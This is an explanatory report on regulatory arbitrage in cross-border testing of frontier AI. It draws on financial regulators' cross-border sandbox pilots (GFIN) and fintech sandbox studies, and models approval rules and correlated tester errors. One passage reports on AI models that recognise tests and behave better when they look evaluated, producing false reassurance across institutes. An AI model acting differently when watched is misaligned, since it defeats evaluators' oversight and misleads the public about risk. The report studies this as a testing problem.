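# Cross-border testing of frontier AI and the problem of regulatory arbitrage

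## How firms can choose between regulators, and how shared testing changes the choice

In cross-border testing of frontier AI, public bodies in several countries test the same AI model, or accept one another's test results, before its developer releases it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time, such as the newest systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests look for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. For instance, a tester might check whether the model will help a novice break into a company's network.

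In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier AI under voluntary agreements with developers. Its American counterpart is the Department of Commerce's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI), which has had that name since 2026. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions, including the EU and India, in government-led efforts of this kind.

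A developer can sell one model in dozens of countries on the day of release. All of their governments have a stake in whether it is safe, but many lack the staff to find out. Sharing the work is the obvious remedy, but a developer that can choose between several testers may pick the least demanding. Long before anyone tested a language model, financial regulators, aviation authorities and software certifiers had to consider whether shared testing makes this more or less common.

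### Regulatory arbitrage and forum shopping

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business to fall under lighter rules while it does essentially the same thing. In *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, Murray (2026) traces the term to discussions of offshore finance in the deregulation era and complains that some people now use it for any avoidance of law.

Victor Fleischer, then a law professor at Colorado, offered what he called the first comprehensive theory of regulatory arbitrage. In his abstract, in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), the parties to a deal find a gap between its economics and its regulatory treatment, then restructure it to save regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics of the deal". Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, retells his example of a company that would control its managers more cheaply if it incorporated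 in Delaware, but chooses Bermuda for the tax saving, although its business is the same in either place. Fleischer considers this rational as long as the regulatory saving exceeds the extra transaction costs.

He also listed five things that constrain firms: legal rules that apply to a deal's substance rather than its form, transaction costs, the lawyers' reputations, ethics, and the political capital a firm needs to get approvals. He thought the reputational and ethical constraints were almost trivial in practice.

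Some arbitrage works by relabelling an activity, as when Uber classes its drivers as something other than employees. The kind that matters more for testing works by changing jurisdiction, and Pollman gives two examples. Ahead of the EU's new privacy regulation in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. After litigation in the Netherlands, the Scandinavian founders of Kazaa, a music-sharing program, sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law.

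A firm's choice of regulator can impose losses on people who had no part in it. *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage* (Riles, 2016) opens with the insurer AIG, whose London traders brought the parent company close to failure in 2008. Their trading was largely beyond the reach of American regulators, yet American taxpayers became liable for $182 billion.

Forum shopping is a form of arbitrage in which a firm picks the regulator or tester most likely to approve its product. For example, a crypto company that wants to sell across the European Union needs a licence from only one member state, because a "passport" rule lets it use that licence in the rest. This gives it a strong incentive to find the country with the fastest and least thorough review.

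Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that regulatory arbitrage, unlike ordinary arbitrage, does not close the price gap it exploits. When one share has two prices, traders buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one until the prices meet. But suppose capital rules add 1% to the cost of a $100 share held by a bank, and only 0.5% to the cost of an equivalent derivative. The same economic position costs $101 as a share and $100.50 as a derivative, and trading cannot remove the 50-cent gap, which lasts until a political process changes the rule.

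Pollman argues that firms are restrained because laws come in bundles. A company that moves for one lenient statute also takes on the new country's courts, labour market and investors. This should strongly deter an AI developer from moving, since it can't easily relocate its engineers and data centres. But to use a tester in another country, a developer only has to give that tester access to the model. Pollman also argues that arbitrage gets easier the more freely a firm can pick laws one at a time. An agreement to accept foreign test results lets a developer choose where it is tested without taking on the rest of that country's laws.

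### Four things people call cooperation

Regulators already use sandboxes, which let firms try out new products under supervision for a limited time before full approval, sometimes with some rules relaxed. For example, a payments start-up might serve 500 customers for six months without holding the capital a full licence requires. In a cross-border testbed, several jurisdictions test the same product together or in sequence. The Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, has tried this. Officials tend to call all of this "cooperation", a word that covers at least four different activities.

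The lightest form of cooperation is exchanging information, where regulators tell each other what they found but still make their own decisions. *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) describes several degrees of cooperation on incident reporting alone. The two bodies could build a common registry, align their definitions of an "incident", pass on reports they receive at home, or keep the most sensitive cases to themselves.

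Joint testing goes further because the testers examine the same model together. They may still disagree about what the results mean, and they don't have to reach a single verdict.

Under mutual recognition, one jurisdiction accepts another's approval or test result as if it were its own. Laboratory accreditation has long worked this way. Members of arrangements under two international bodies, IAF and ILAC, accept each other's accreditations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their AI governance, scores membership of those arrangements separately from memoranda and joint statements. That is sensible, because a country can sign memoranda without letting another country make any decisions for it.

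Under a common standard, governments all apply the same methods or the same pass mark, though each may insist on running the test itself. In February 2026 the international network of AI institutes agreed on principles for evaluations, including reproducibility and transparency. According to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026), the members had not yet settled what information they should share. So governments don't move through the four approaches in a fixed order.

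The effect of a common testing standard depends largely on whether regulators also recognize each other's results, and vice versa. If they share a standard but don't recognize each other's results, a developer has to repeat the same test in each jurisdiction. This is tedious and expensive, but the developer gains nothing by choosing between regulators unless one of them tests carelessly. When regulators accept each other's results without sharing a standard, the developer needs only one test and can choose how strict it is.

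Testing is also different from approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a future "release gate" at which regulators could refuse to authorise a risky model, or demand more safeguards first, based on independent tests. Britain and Japan have no such gate, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that their evaluators cannot compel changes to a model whatever they find. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The decision rules that follow therefore describe what governments might build, and what regulators in other industries have built, more than what happens to AI models today.

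### How several verdicts become one

Suppose three regulators score products on the same 100-point scale and set pass marks of 40, 60 and 80. Under an all-must-approve rule, the effective pass mark is 80, because a product must satisfy even the strictest regulator. It falls to 40 under a one-approval rule, where approval from any regulator lets a product go ahead everywhere.

| Product's score | Each regulator decides for its own market | One approval is enough | All must approve |
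|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Sells in 1 market | Sells in all 3 | Sells in none |
| 70 | Sells in 2 markets | Sells in all 3 | Sells in none |
| 90 | Sells in all 3 | Sells in all 3 | Sells in all 3 |

Under the one-approval rule, the developer of the product that scores 50 gains two markets without improving the product. It also loses its reason to improve, because raising the score from 50 to 60 wins another market only when regulators decide separately.

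Even when regulators don't intend to differ, their testers can reach different results because tests miss things. Suppose five testers work independently and each misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If all five must approve the product, the flaw gets through only when they all miss it, which happens 0.032% of the time (0.2⁵). If the developer can try each tester until one approves, the flaw gets through when any of them misses it, which happens about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

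| Rule | Dangerous flaw gets through | Safe product refused |
|---|---|---|
| One tester decides | 20% | 10% |
| All five must approve | 0.032% | 41% |
| Any one of five may approve | 67% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must approve | 5.8% | 0.9% |

If all five regulators must approve a product, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe one, then a safe product is approved 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and refused the other 41%. Most developers would object to those odds, and a public that wants useful products should too.

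*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines this trade-off by comparing hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one unit can accept it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees and examines how much consensus to require, given the costs of accepting bad projects, rejecting good ones and evaluating them. The committee in the three-of-five row is appealing because it makes both kinds of error less often than a single tester. But 5.8% may still be far too high an error rate for a flaw that could cause a catastrophe.

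Most of the 67% figure comes from repeated attempts. The flaw gets through 20% of the time with one try, 36% with two, and 49% with three. If the testers told each other about every application and treated the first verdict as final, the figure would fall to 20%. This wouldn't stop a developer that already knows which tester is the most lenient from going there first.

### When testers make the same mistakes

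The 0.032% figure holds only if the five testers miss flaws independently. Testers who cooperate closely share question sets, software and training, so they also share blind spots. In the extreme case, all five run the same test in the same way. They then all catch a flaw or all miss it, and the flaw gets through 20% of the time, as it would with only one tester.

When testers share a method, even a small blind spot in it makes their unanimous approval much less protective. Suppose each tester still misses 20% of dangerous flaws overall, but the common method cannot detect one flaw in ten, and errors on the other nine remain independent. The all-must-approve rule now lets a flaw through 10% of the time, some 300 times as often as before. If the blind spot covers only one flaw in a hundred, the figure is about 1%, thirty times the original. Sharing a method also makes shopping for a lenient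 tester less likely to succeed. In the one-in-ten case, the chance of finding some tester who misses the flaw drops from 67% to 50%.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) deals with models that recognise when someone is testing them, which is a particular reason to expect shared errors in AI testing. If a model behaves better whenever its input looks like a test, every institute that uses similar-looking tests will record the same reassuring but wrong result. Nabilou (2017), a legal scholar, made a related argument about finance, calling harmonisation and similar cures for arbitrage by hedge funds "at best misguided and at worst systemic risk amplifiers". That seems too sweeping for AI testing, since institutes could agree on a pass mark and still use different methods to measure whether models meet it. But using different methods costs more, and governments want to cooperate in large part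 to save money by sharing them.

### The home-country veto

Neither rule addresses whether testers can get access to the product. A firm's home regulator supervises it where it is based, and host regulators are responsible for the other markets where it sells. Most leading AI developers are based in the United States, and the American government can decide whether to allow foreigners any access to a model.

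The US government has intervened in both testers' and customers' access to American models. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with AISI. It reversed that decision in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes 18 days in June 2026 when two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide because of the US government.

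This home-country veto applies before any approvals are counted, so five foreign testers could all give approval and still receive nothing. It can also mean that a product goes on sale in a host country whose institute never saw it beforehand.

### Weakest links and best shots

The two approval rules correspond to two kinds of public good, something everyone enjoys whoever pays for it, such as clean air or flood protection. Textbooks usually assume that the total is the sum of what each person contributes. In a 1983 paper, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described other possibilities. If each household builds the stretch of sea wall in front of its own house, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, so everyone's protection is the minimum of the individual efforts. Hirshleifer's short 1985 correction to that paper, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what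 person i contributes and X is what the community gets. In a best-shot case the maximum counts instead, as when several laboratories look for one vaccine and the best of them supplies everybody.

When a firm needs approval from only one regulator, regulatory care is a weakest-link good, because the most careless regulator sets the level for all. Requiring every regulator to approve means the strictest one sets the level, which makes care roughly a best-shot good.

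Hirshleifer concluded, contrary to what most people would guess, that free riding should be mildest in the weakest-link case, because anyone who slacks lowers their own protection and everyone else's. It should be worst in the best-shot case, where the others can contribute nothing once someone has made the largest effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on people who chose their contributions in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

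Applied to testing, this theory suggests that the all-must-approve rule is weaker than it looks. Four of the five testers may assume that the strictest will catch any problem, and approve models without testing them carefully. The chance that all five miss a problem then rises from 0.032% back towards one tester's 20%. The theory makes the one-approval rule look better than it probably is, because it assumes that everyone contributing to a defence wants it to hold. That assumption fails for a regulator that gains jobs, fees or prestige from approving foreign firms' products while most of the harm would fall on other countries.

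### Two hypotheses

Shared testing could remove the gain from shopping between regulators. Firms shop because regulators differ, and Partnoy quotes the legal scholar Jordan Barry as saying that there is no risk of arbitrage where there is no gap. If every country applied the same test and accepted the others' results, a developer would get the same answer wherever it went. Tshilidzi Marwala makes this case for AI in *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published by the United Nations University in March 2026. He fears that developers will move to wherever safety audits are lightest, and his first remedy is mutual recognition of core safety standards. Cooperation also saves honest developers from repeating tests and lets testers learn that a model has already failed elsewhere.

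One concern is that shared testing gives developers more to gain from finding one lenient tester. In the example with three pass marks, a lenient regulator's approval gives a developer access to one market when countries decide separately, and to all three, without relocating, when they recognise each other's approvals. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts this type of "sandbox arbitrage" inside the EU unless national authorities coordinate closely, because the sandboxes may differ in practice even though taking part in any one of them is meant to have the same legal effect in every member state.

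The effect of shared testing depends largely on whether regulators apply the same standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules up to June 2026, finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and on scope. Two regulators can also adopt the same text and enforce it differently. In finance, harmonisation still has supporters partly because it "feels like the obvious answer" to arbitrage, as a Jotwell reviewer writes in praising Riles for showing why it fails. Beylin (2020), in *Designing Regulation for Mobile Financial Markets*, objects that the scholarship in favour of harmonisation is theoretical. Most arguments against harmonising AI rules are theoretical too.

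Both views depend on the developer wanting approval, and it may prefer to do without. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game in which a company can comply, evade the rules or leave the market. Leaving is a real threat to a host country with no frontier developers of its own. In December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, opposed compulsory tests for a similar reason, warning in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) that rules Britain made alone could restrict its access to technology developed abroad. A rule that every member must approve a product depends on the members' willingness to go without it together, because the developer can skip the strict members if others will take the product anyway.

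The hypotheses predict different patterns of applications and approvals. If shared testing removes the gain from shopping for a regulator, applications should be spread out according to where firms do business, and regulators should rarely approve a product that another has rejected. If shared testing increases that gain, applications should cluster soon after recognition begins in the one or two places with the fastest or least demanding procedures. Clustering alone would not show which hypothesis is right, since firms also gather where the regulator is competent.

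## The Global Financial Innovation Network's cross-border tests

In February 2018 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, asked for views on a "global sandbox" in which a firm could test one product in several jurisdictions at once. The FCA recognised that this would be an enormous task, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Moots Global Sandbox* (2018). As an interim step, it suggested an international college of regulators that firms could approach together.

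The result was closer to the interim step. In August 2018 the FCA and its partners renamed the project the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN). In its founding consultation, GFIN (2018) explained that a sandbox was only one tool and that regulators without one should be able to join. Members would exchange information, work on policy together and help firms run trials across borders. They would supply their own staff, and the network would have no rules to enforce. The consultation drew 99 responses from 26 jurisdictions, and the FCA calls them overwhelmingly positive in *Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN)*. The network formally launched in January 2019.

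The founders suggested in the consultation that closer policy dialogue and knowledge sharing might reduce regulatory arbitrage, and GFIN (2019) repeated the hope in a report on its first year. But the members ruled out harmonised standards as a goal, so the gaps between national rules would remain, and regulators would at best know more about the firms that used those gaps.

### The 2019 pilot

GFIN gave firms one month, until the end of February 2019, to apply for a pilot round of cross-border tests. The law firm Orrick (2019) noted that a firm had to meet the application requirements of every jurisdiction in which it wanted to test. Each regulator would decide for itself whether the proposal passed. This is close to the all-must-approve rule, except that a regulator's refusal applied only to its own market.

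Seventeen regulators took part and received 44 applications. GFIN described how the applications were handled in a lessons-learned report, *Cross-Border Testing* (2020). Firms had to apply separately to each regulator and filed four to six applications on average. At least one firm filed 14. (GFIN later put the maximum at 17, which would mean that a firm applied to every regulator in the pilot.) Members then had to share the applications with one another to check whether a firm had given different regulators conflicting information.

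The regulators published no definition of "cross-border testing" because they assumed its meaning was clear. They expected applications from firms that wanted to try one product in several markets, or whose business was inherently international, such as sending money abroad. Some applicants fit that description. Others wanted to test in one country after another, and some only wanted one regulator to introduce them to the next so they could explore a new market. Firms in that last group applied to many more regulators than GFIN had expected. Applicants also misunderstood what each regulator was responsible for, and some applied to regulators that had no authority over their product.

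In April 2019 the members chose eight firms to draft test plans. The FCA's announcement, reprinted in Finadium's *FCA announces GFIN cross-border testing pilot next steps*, named the firms and the regulators considering each test.

| Firm | Product | Regulators considering a test |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaPoint | Software for issuing, holding and trading digital assets | Bermuda, Lithuania |
| ATLANT | Platform for digital shares and debt | Bahrain, Jersey, Lithuania, Singapore |
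| Coinvestion | Blockchain platform for investing in real estate | Bermuda, British Columbia, Jersey, Lithuania, Singapore |
| DACX | Cross-border transactions in tokenised currencies and commodities | Astana, others to be confirmed |
| Ascent RegTech | Software that tracks a firm's regulatory obligations | Australia, Britain, Dubai, Hong Kong, Ontario, Quebec |
| Onfido | Digital identity that customers can reuse | Britain, Hong Kong, Lithuania, Ontario |
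| Starling Trust | Software that predicts misconduct inside banks | Australia, Britain, Dubai, Hong Kong |
| Tradle | Identity checks for new customers | Abu Dhabi, Britain |

The FCA said that being on this list did not mean regulatory approval or even guarantee a test. It also said that some regulators had told applicants they could go ahead without a sandbox.

Firms and regulators then discussed the plans in emails and calls for six months. In June 2019, GFIN listed enabling cross-border tests among its first-year achievements. In January 2020, it reported that none of the eight firms could begin a test because none had produced a plan that satisfied each jurisdiction.

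Some of the firms weren't ready because their products were still in development. Several others could not find partners abroad. This was a particular problem for sellers of "RegTech", software that helps financial firms comply with regulations. For example, a start-up may not need a licence to sell a program that checks the identity of a bank's new customers. But a regulator's sandbox may admit only licensed firms, so the start-up has to bring a bank with it, and it may need a different bank in each country.

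Stephen Scott, a founder of Starling Trust, told Snaith and Kay of the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, that his company had to consider early on whether it wanted to work with a different firm in each market. Scott also found banks cautious and slow to try new technology, especially when it ran on sensitive internal data, and he thought they were right to be. A regulator can't do much about that caution. Some GFIN members could help firms find partners, but others had no mandate to do so.

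GFIN also noticed a lack of applications from large or international firms. It blamed the short application window and perhaps its own failure to explain the benefits. These firms may also have had little to gain, because a bank licensed in ten countries already has contacts at all ten regulators and has little need for GFIN to introduce it.

### What GFIN changed

GFIN planned to open its second round, Cohort 1.0, in the first half of 2020 but did not open it until 28 October. GFIN (2020) announced at the launch that firms had nine weeks to apply and that 23 regulators on five continents were taking part.

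A single online form replaced the separate applications. A "regulatory compendium" set out what each regulator supervised, what support it offered and what it required of firms that wanted to test. Each firm would have a lead regulator, which would answer its questions and collect responses from the other regulators. GFIN later presented lead regulators as new, although it had written in 2019 that the pilot also had one. The change seems to be that each firm now got its own. For firms that reached the planning stage, GFIN also wrote a joint template so that all the regulators involved could discuss the same document.

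GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* told applicants to give a reason for each jurisdiction they chose and to expect a test of about six months. They had to apply to at least two jurisdictions. If a firm's home regulator belonged to GFIN but was not taking part in the tests, the firm might need a letter from that regulator saying it did not object.

Most of these changes dealt with paperwork and confusion, which had wasted a lot of time in the pilot but weren't the main reason that eight selected firms failed to start a test. A better form, for example, did not help a start-up find a partner bank in Hong Kong.

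### The 2020–21 cohort

| | 2019 pilot | 2020–21 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | 17 | 23 |
| Time to apply | One month | Nine weeks |
| Applications | 44 | 38 |
| Firms drafting test plans | 8 | 9 |
| Live tests | 0 | 2 |
| Live tests across a national border | 0 | 1 |

Applications fell despite the longer window and the six extra regulators. Regulators quoted in GFIN's report on the cohort, *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022), said some firms missed the deadline or never heard about the scheme. The share of applicants that reached the planning stage rose from 18% to 24%, a difference of one firm.

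Most applicants were RegTech companies. GFIN was not surprised, because many of the participating jurisdictions let such companies operate without a licence, which made cross-border tests easier to arrange. The scheme therefore mostly attracted products over which regulators had the least power. A new kind of loan or a crypto exchange would have been a harder test of cooperation, because each regulator would have had to decide whether to let the public use it.

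Between January and March 2021, each regulator assessed the applications it had received against its own criteria. These varied widely. Only some regulators accepted unlicensed firms into their sandboxes, for instance. GFIN had warned that it would not harmonise the criteria, and many firms, some of which had chosen more than a dozen regulators, could not satisfy all of those they had chosen.

GFIN's report is inconsistent about how many regulators a firm had to satisfy. According to two passages, firms had to meet the criteria of every jurisdiction to which they had applied. According to another, an application went forward if it met the criteria of "more than one regulator". If a firm applied to six regulators and each independently had a 60% chance of finding it eligible, it would have about a 5% chance of satisfying all six and about a 96% chance of satisfying at least two.

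The looser rule probably applied. GFIN had told applicants in its guidance that only some of the regulators they chose might accept them, and that they could then design a test with that group. But if so, it is hard to see why GFIN blamed so many failures on firms being unable to satisfy all their chosen regulators.

Applicants again had problems with partners. Some had none in the countries they had chosen, and some believed the regulators would find partners for them. GFIN called this belief a misunderstanding, but had encouraged it. In its report on the pilot, GFIN had said it hoped the compendium would show where regulators could help link firms with partners.

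The new definition had not settled what a cross-border test was, either. GFIN's report defines it as an initiative to test innovative products "across more than one country or jurisdiction", whereas its guidance to applicants described an environment for trying out and expanding products in several jurisdictions, at once or in turn. Regulators in different places continued to interpret the concept differently. Some firms submitted ideas that were too early to test.

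Nine firms began drafting test plans in April 2021. Two went on to live tests. GFIN wrote that "the remaining six" either withdrew or failed to get the regulators to agree to their plans, which leaves one firm unaccounted for.

The regulators began this stage without agreeing on confidentiality, data sharing, staffing or how they would work together. They had to settle these matters while firms waited, and GFIN concluded that agreeing beforehand could have prevented delays. The pandemic ruled out in-person meetings, which made unfamiliar products harder to understand. Some proposals needed approvals for which a jurisdiction had no precedent, so its regulator could not predict how much work they would involve.

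Much of the extra work fell on the lead regulators. They had to follow up on answers across time zones for 38 applications and 23 regulators, then help write the plans. When the live tests ran short of data analysts and IT specialists, the lead regulators supplied more of their own staff. A single point of contact made the process easier for firms largely because the lead regulator's staff did the coordinating for them. Since GFIN relied on staff lent by its members, a regulator that volunteered to lead was supplying staff for a service that the others shared.

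The first live tests began in July 2021, about eight months after applications opened, and the test phase ended in December. GFIN had written in 2019 that a delay of a few months could decide whether an innovative firm succeeded. The whole process took 14 months, and a leading AI developer can release several models in that time.

### The two live tests

Bedrock AI, a Canadian company, makes software that searches corporate disclosures for signs of misconduct or an approaching crisis. The Ontario Securities Commission led the test, and the securities regulators of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec joined it. All four are Canadian provincial regulators, and they tested the version of the tool for the Canadian market. The test still qualified as cross-border because GFIN's definition covered jurisdictions as well as countries.

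The regulators tried the tool on sample disclosure documents. They reported that it found probable warning signs in seconds, a task that would take an expert forensic analyst several hours. GFIN published no figures on how many troubled companies the tool missed or how many sound ones it flagged, so outsiders can't judge how well it worked.

The participants also had not agreed on what would count as success before they began. Further discussion of the evaluation criteria led them to turn the product into "SupTech" (software for supervisors) and give it clear measures of success. The regulators were then testing a tool they might use themselves, which is sensible but closer to a customer's trial than to a safety test.

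The other company, Business Reporting – Advisory Group (BR-AG), is Polish and sells reporting software to financial institutions and regulators. The Bank of Lithuania led its test, and no Polish regulator took part. Five other authorities approved BR-AG for their sandboxes: Bermuda's regulator, the central banks of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and the regulators of two financial centres, Abu Dhabi Global Market and Astana in Kazakhstan. Of the 82 applications in the two rounds, only BR-AG's led to a test across national borders.

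BR-AG used its platform to build a template for banks, investment firms and insurers to report climate and sustainability risks. The participants produced a version for each industry and compared the test results with records that had already passed data-quality checks. GFIN called the results promising but again gave no measurements. It wrote that work continued on adapting the template to particular jurisdictions.

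Six regulators worked on one product under one plan, which nobody in the pilot had achieved. But the product was a reporting template, so no customer would have lost savings if it had failed. The regulators never had to decide together whether a product was too dangerous to sell, or what to do if only one of them thought so.

Most of the regulators in the test phase kept working with the firms afterwards. Bedrock AI also worked with Australia's securities regulator, which had not been part of its test, and won an Australian government grant. So the company got help in a foreign market, but through direct contact with one regulator.

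### The network since 2022

No second cohort appears to have run. The FCA chairs the network, and its GFIN page still lists 31 December 2020 as the closing date for applications to the first cohort and mentions no other cohort.

GFIN has since turned to events and reports. In September 2023 the FCA hosted a "TechSprint" on greenwashing, or making a product look greener than it is. According to the FCA (2023), 13 firms worked with 15 international regulators and organisations in the FCA's Digital Sandbox. This arrangement avoided most of the problems of the earlier rounds, because everyone used one regulator's facilities and no firm needed permission to operate in each jurisdiction.

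The FCA and its counterpart in Dubai, the DFSA, then led a project on AI that deals directly with consumers, such as automated investment advice. Participants in the project's 2024 roundtables proposed a formal working group on AI, according to A&O Shearman's *Global Financial Innovation Network report on use*. The project's report was meant to share knowledge, not to serve as guidance. The DFSA (2025) said that the project could lead to a feasibility study for a "global AI sandbox". Such a sandbox would be broadly similar to the FCA's original idea in 2018, and would cover AI in financial services rather than frontier models in general.

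In 2026 the network held its annual meeting in Jersey, with 27 delegates attending in person and more than 50 online. Ainsworth, who works for the island's regulator, writes in *Jersey, GFIN, and the practical future of financial regulation* that they discussed digital assets, AI and digital identity, but does not mention cross-border tests. GFIN began with 12 members and now has more than 90. Regulators evidently find it useful to exchange information, which takes far fewer resources than running a test together.

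### Whether firms shopped for a lenient regulator

GFIN's record contains no clear case of forum shopping, but the scheme gave firms little reason to try it. GFIN never offered mutual recognition, so each regulator could admit a firm to a test only in its own market. Even if Bermuda's regulator was lenient, for example, its acceptance allowed a firm to test only in Bermuda.

GFIN's guidance suggested that a firm might "gain credibility" by completing tests in several jurisdictions. An investor or a foreign bank might well treat a completed test as a sign of quality, even though the FCA said that selection was not approval. A firm that mainly wanted the credential would then have had a reason to look for undemanding regulators. Only two tests were completed, too few to show whether any firm reasoned this way.

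Some of GFIN's improvements would also have made it easier to shop for a lax regulator if approvals had been worth more. The single form made it easy to apply to a dozen regulators, and the compendium let firms compare their requirements side by side, which would help a firm find either a competent regulator or a lax one. Firms could also carry on with whichever regulators accepted them, so a strict regulator could keep a firm out of its own market but could not stop the test.

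However, the regulators could see much more of what a firm was doing than if it had approached them one by one. During the pilot, they checked a firm's applications against each other for contradictions. In the second round, the lead regulator gathered the responses of all the regulators that a firm had chosen. It is less clear how much the other regulators knew. GFIN's guidance said that the chosen regulators would share all information about a test, and that other members might see test data if it contained nothing personal or commercially confidential. According to GFIN's 2022 report, the application form went to all 23 participating regulators. In the notes to the form, GFIN (2020) warned applicants that regulators might pass their information to other regulators and to law enforcement. These arrangements did not oblige a regulator to act on another's refusal.

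Firms mostly sent their 2020 applications to big financial centres. The regulators of Britain and Singapore each received about 30 of the 38 applications, Hong Kong's central banking authority received 26, Abu Dhabi's financial centre 20 and Dubai's 18. One would expect a financial start-up to look for customers in Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong. Market size makes the choice of Abu Dhabi and Dubai harder to explain, but a firm might choose them for investors, quick service or light rules, and the totals don't distinguish between these reasons.

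Four of the eight pilot firms dealt in digital assets, and none of those four had the FCA among its named regulators. Their regulators were in places such as Bermuda, Jersey, Lithuania and Singapore. The other four firms sold compliance or identity software, and the FCA was considering a test with all of them. The crypto firms may have avoided the FCA because they expected it to be stricter. But the list came out after the first screening, so the FCA may equally have turned them away or lacked authority over what they wanted to do. We can't tell which without knowing where each firm applied, who refused it and where it went next, and GFIN published only the totals and the names of the firms that got through.

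## National fintech sandboxes and the competition for firms

Forum shopping occurs only if regulators gain something by attracting firms and firms respond to what regulators offer. The Global Financial Innovation Network ran too few tests to show much about either condition. National sandboxes for financial technology ("fintech") have dealt with many more firms. The FCA opened the first in 2016. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports that there were 73 in 57 countries by 2021.

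### What regulators gain

Some regulators openly use sandboxes to attract business. Arizona passed the first American fintech sandbox law in 2018 and put its attorney general in charge. On its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the Attorney General's Office calls the sandbox "a strong message that Arizona is leading the way". Its backers, writing for The NewsLink Group (2021), expected the sandbox to draw more firms than rival ones in Wyoming, Utah, Nevada and Florida because participants did not have to be based in Arizona.

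Since 2023 the FCA has had an objective, secondary to consumer protection, to promote Britain's international competitiveness and growth. In its *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective report*, the regulator says it has "fully embraced" this objective and mentions a new service for overseas firms that want to expand into Britain.

A regulator that wants to attract more firms doesn't necessarily lower its standards. The FCA accepted 27% of the 629 applications to its sandbox up to the end of 2023, according to its *10 Year Anniversary* report, and only 13% in 2025, according to its *Innovation Insights*. These rates suggest that the FCA isn't simply trying to admit as many firms as possible. But it also rejects firms because their idea isn't new or they don't need its help, so a low acceptance rate is weak evidence of how strictly it judges risk.

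Most European governments have not competed in this way. *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) counts fintech sandboxes in only 11 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area. Many of the others already had different ways to help new firms or lacked the administrative conditions for a sandbox.

### What a sandbox is worth to a firm

Each firm in the FCA's sandbox gets a case officer, who helps it design its test and work towards full authorisation. According to Deloitte (2018), firms' main reasons for applying included contact with the regulator, the chance to test with real customers and greater credibility.

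The credibility a firm gains from a sandbox can help it attract investment. The FCA reported in 2017 that at least 40% of the firms that completed the first round of tests had received investment during or after testing, according to Out-Law's *Participation in the regulatory sandbox helps fintechs attract investment, says FCA*. This figure is weak evidence of the sandbox's effect unless we know how many similar firms raised money without one.

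In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) used a commercial database of investment deals to follow British fintechs from 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA had accepted 118 firms into its sandbox in five rounds, and 56 of these firms were small enough and had complete enough records for the main analysis.

The FCA selects promising firms, which might have raised more money even without the sandbox. To account for this, Cornelli and colleagues first compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that the FCA would accept later, since both groups passed the same selection. They then matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the chief executive's gender.

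In both comparisons, firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. The researchers put this increase at $700,000 for an average deal. On average, a firm had a 6.1% chance of raising money in any quarter, and entry raised that chance by about three percentage points, an increase of about half.

The 15% and the 50% are hard to reconcile. If firms make 50% more deals of the same size, they should raise about 50% more money. The 15% comes from a regression on the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, which allows for quarters in which a firm raised nothing. Because there are many such quarters, the result depends partly on whether the amount is measured in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cornelli and colleagues report that other methods support their findings, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

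Selection remains a problem too. A firm may apply to the sandbox when it is ready to grow, which is also when it would look for investors. The researchers found no sign that firms about to enter were already raising more than those that entered later, but firms could still have timed their applications to match their plans. The matched comparison is weaker, because the researchers could not observe how good each firm's idea was, and the FCA chose firms partly on that basis. Comparing accepted firms with those the FCA narrowly rejected would be more convincing.

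Hellmann and colleagues studied the same sandbox and got a different answer. They compared the fundraising of 38 sandbox firms with that of 38 similar start-ups, and used company accounts to compare growth within 46 such pairs. The sandbox firms did better than their counterparts but did not improve significantly after taking part, which suggests that the FCA had mostly picked better companies.

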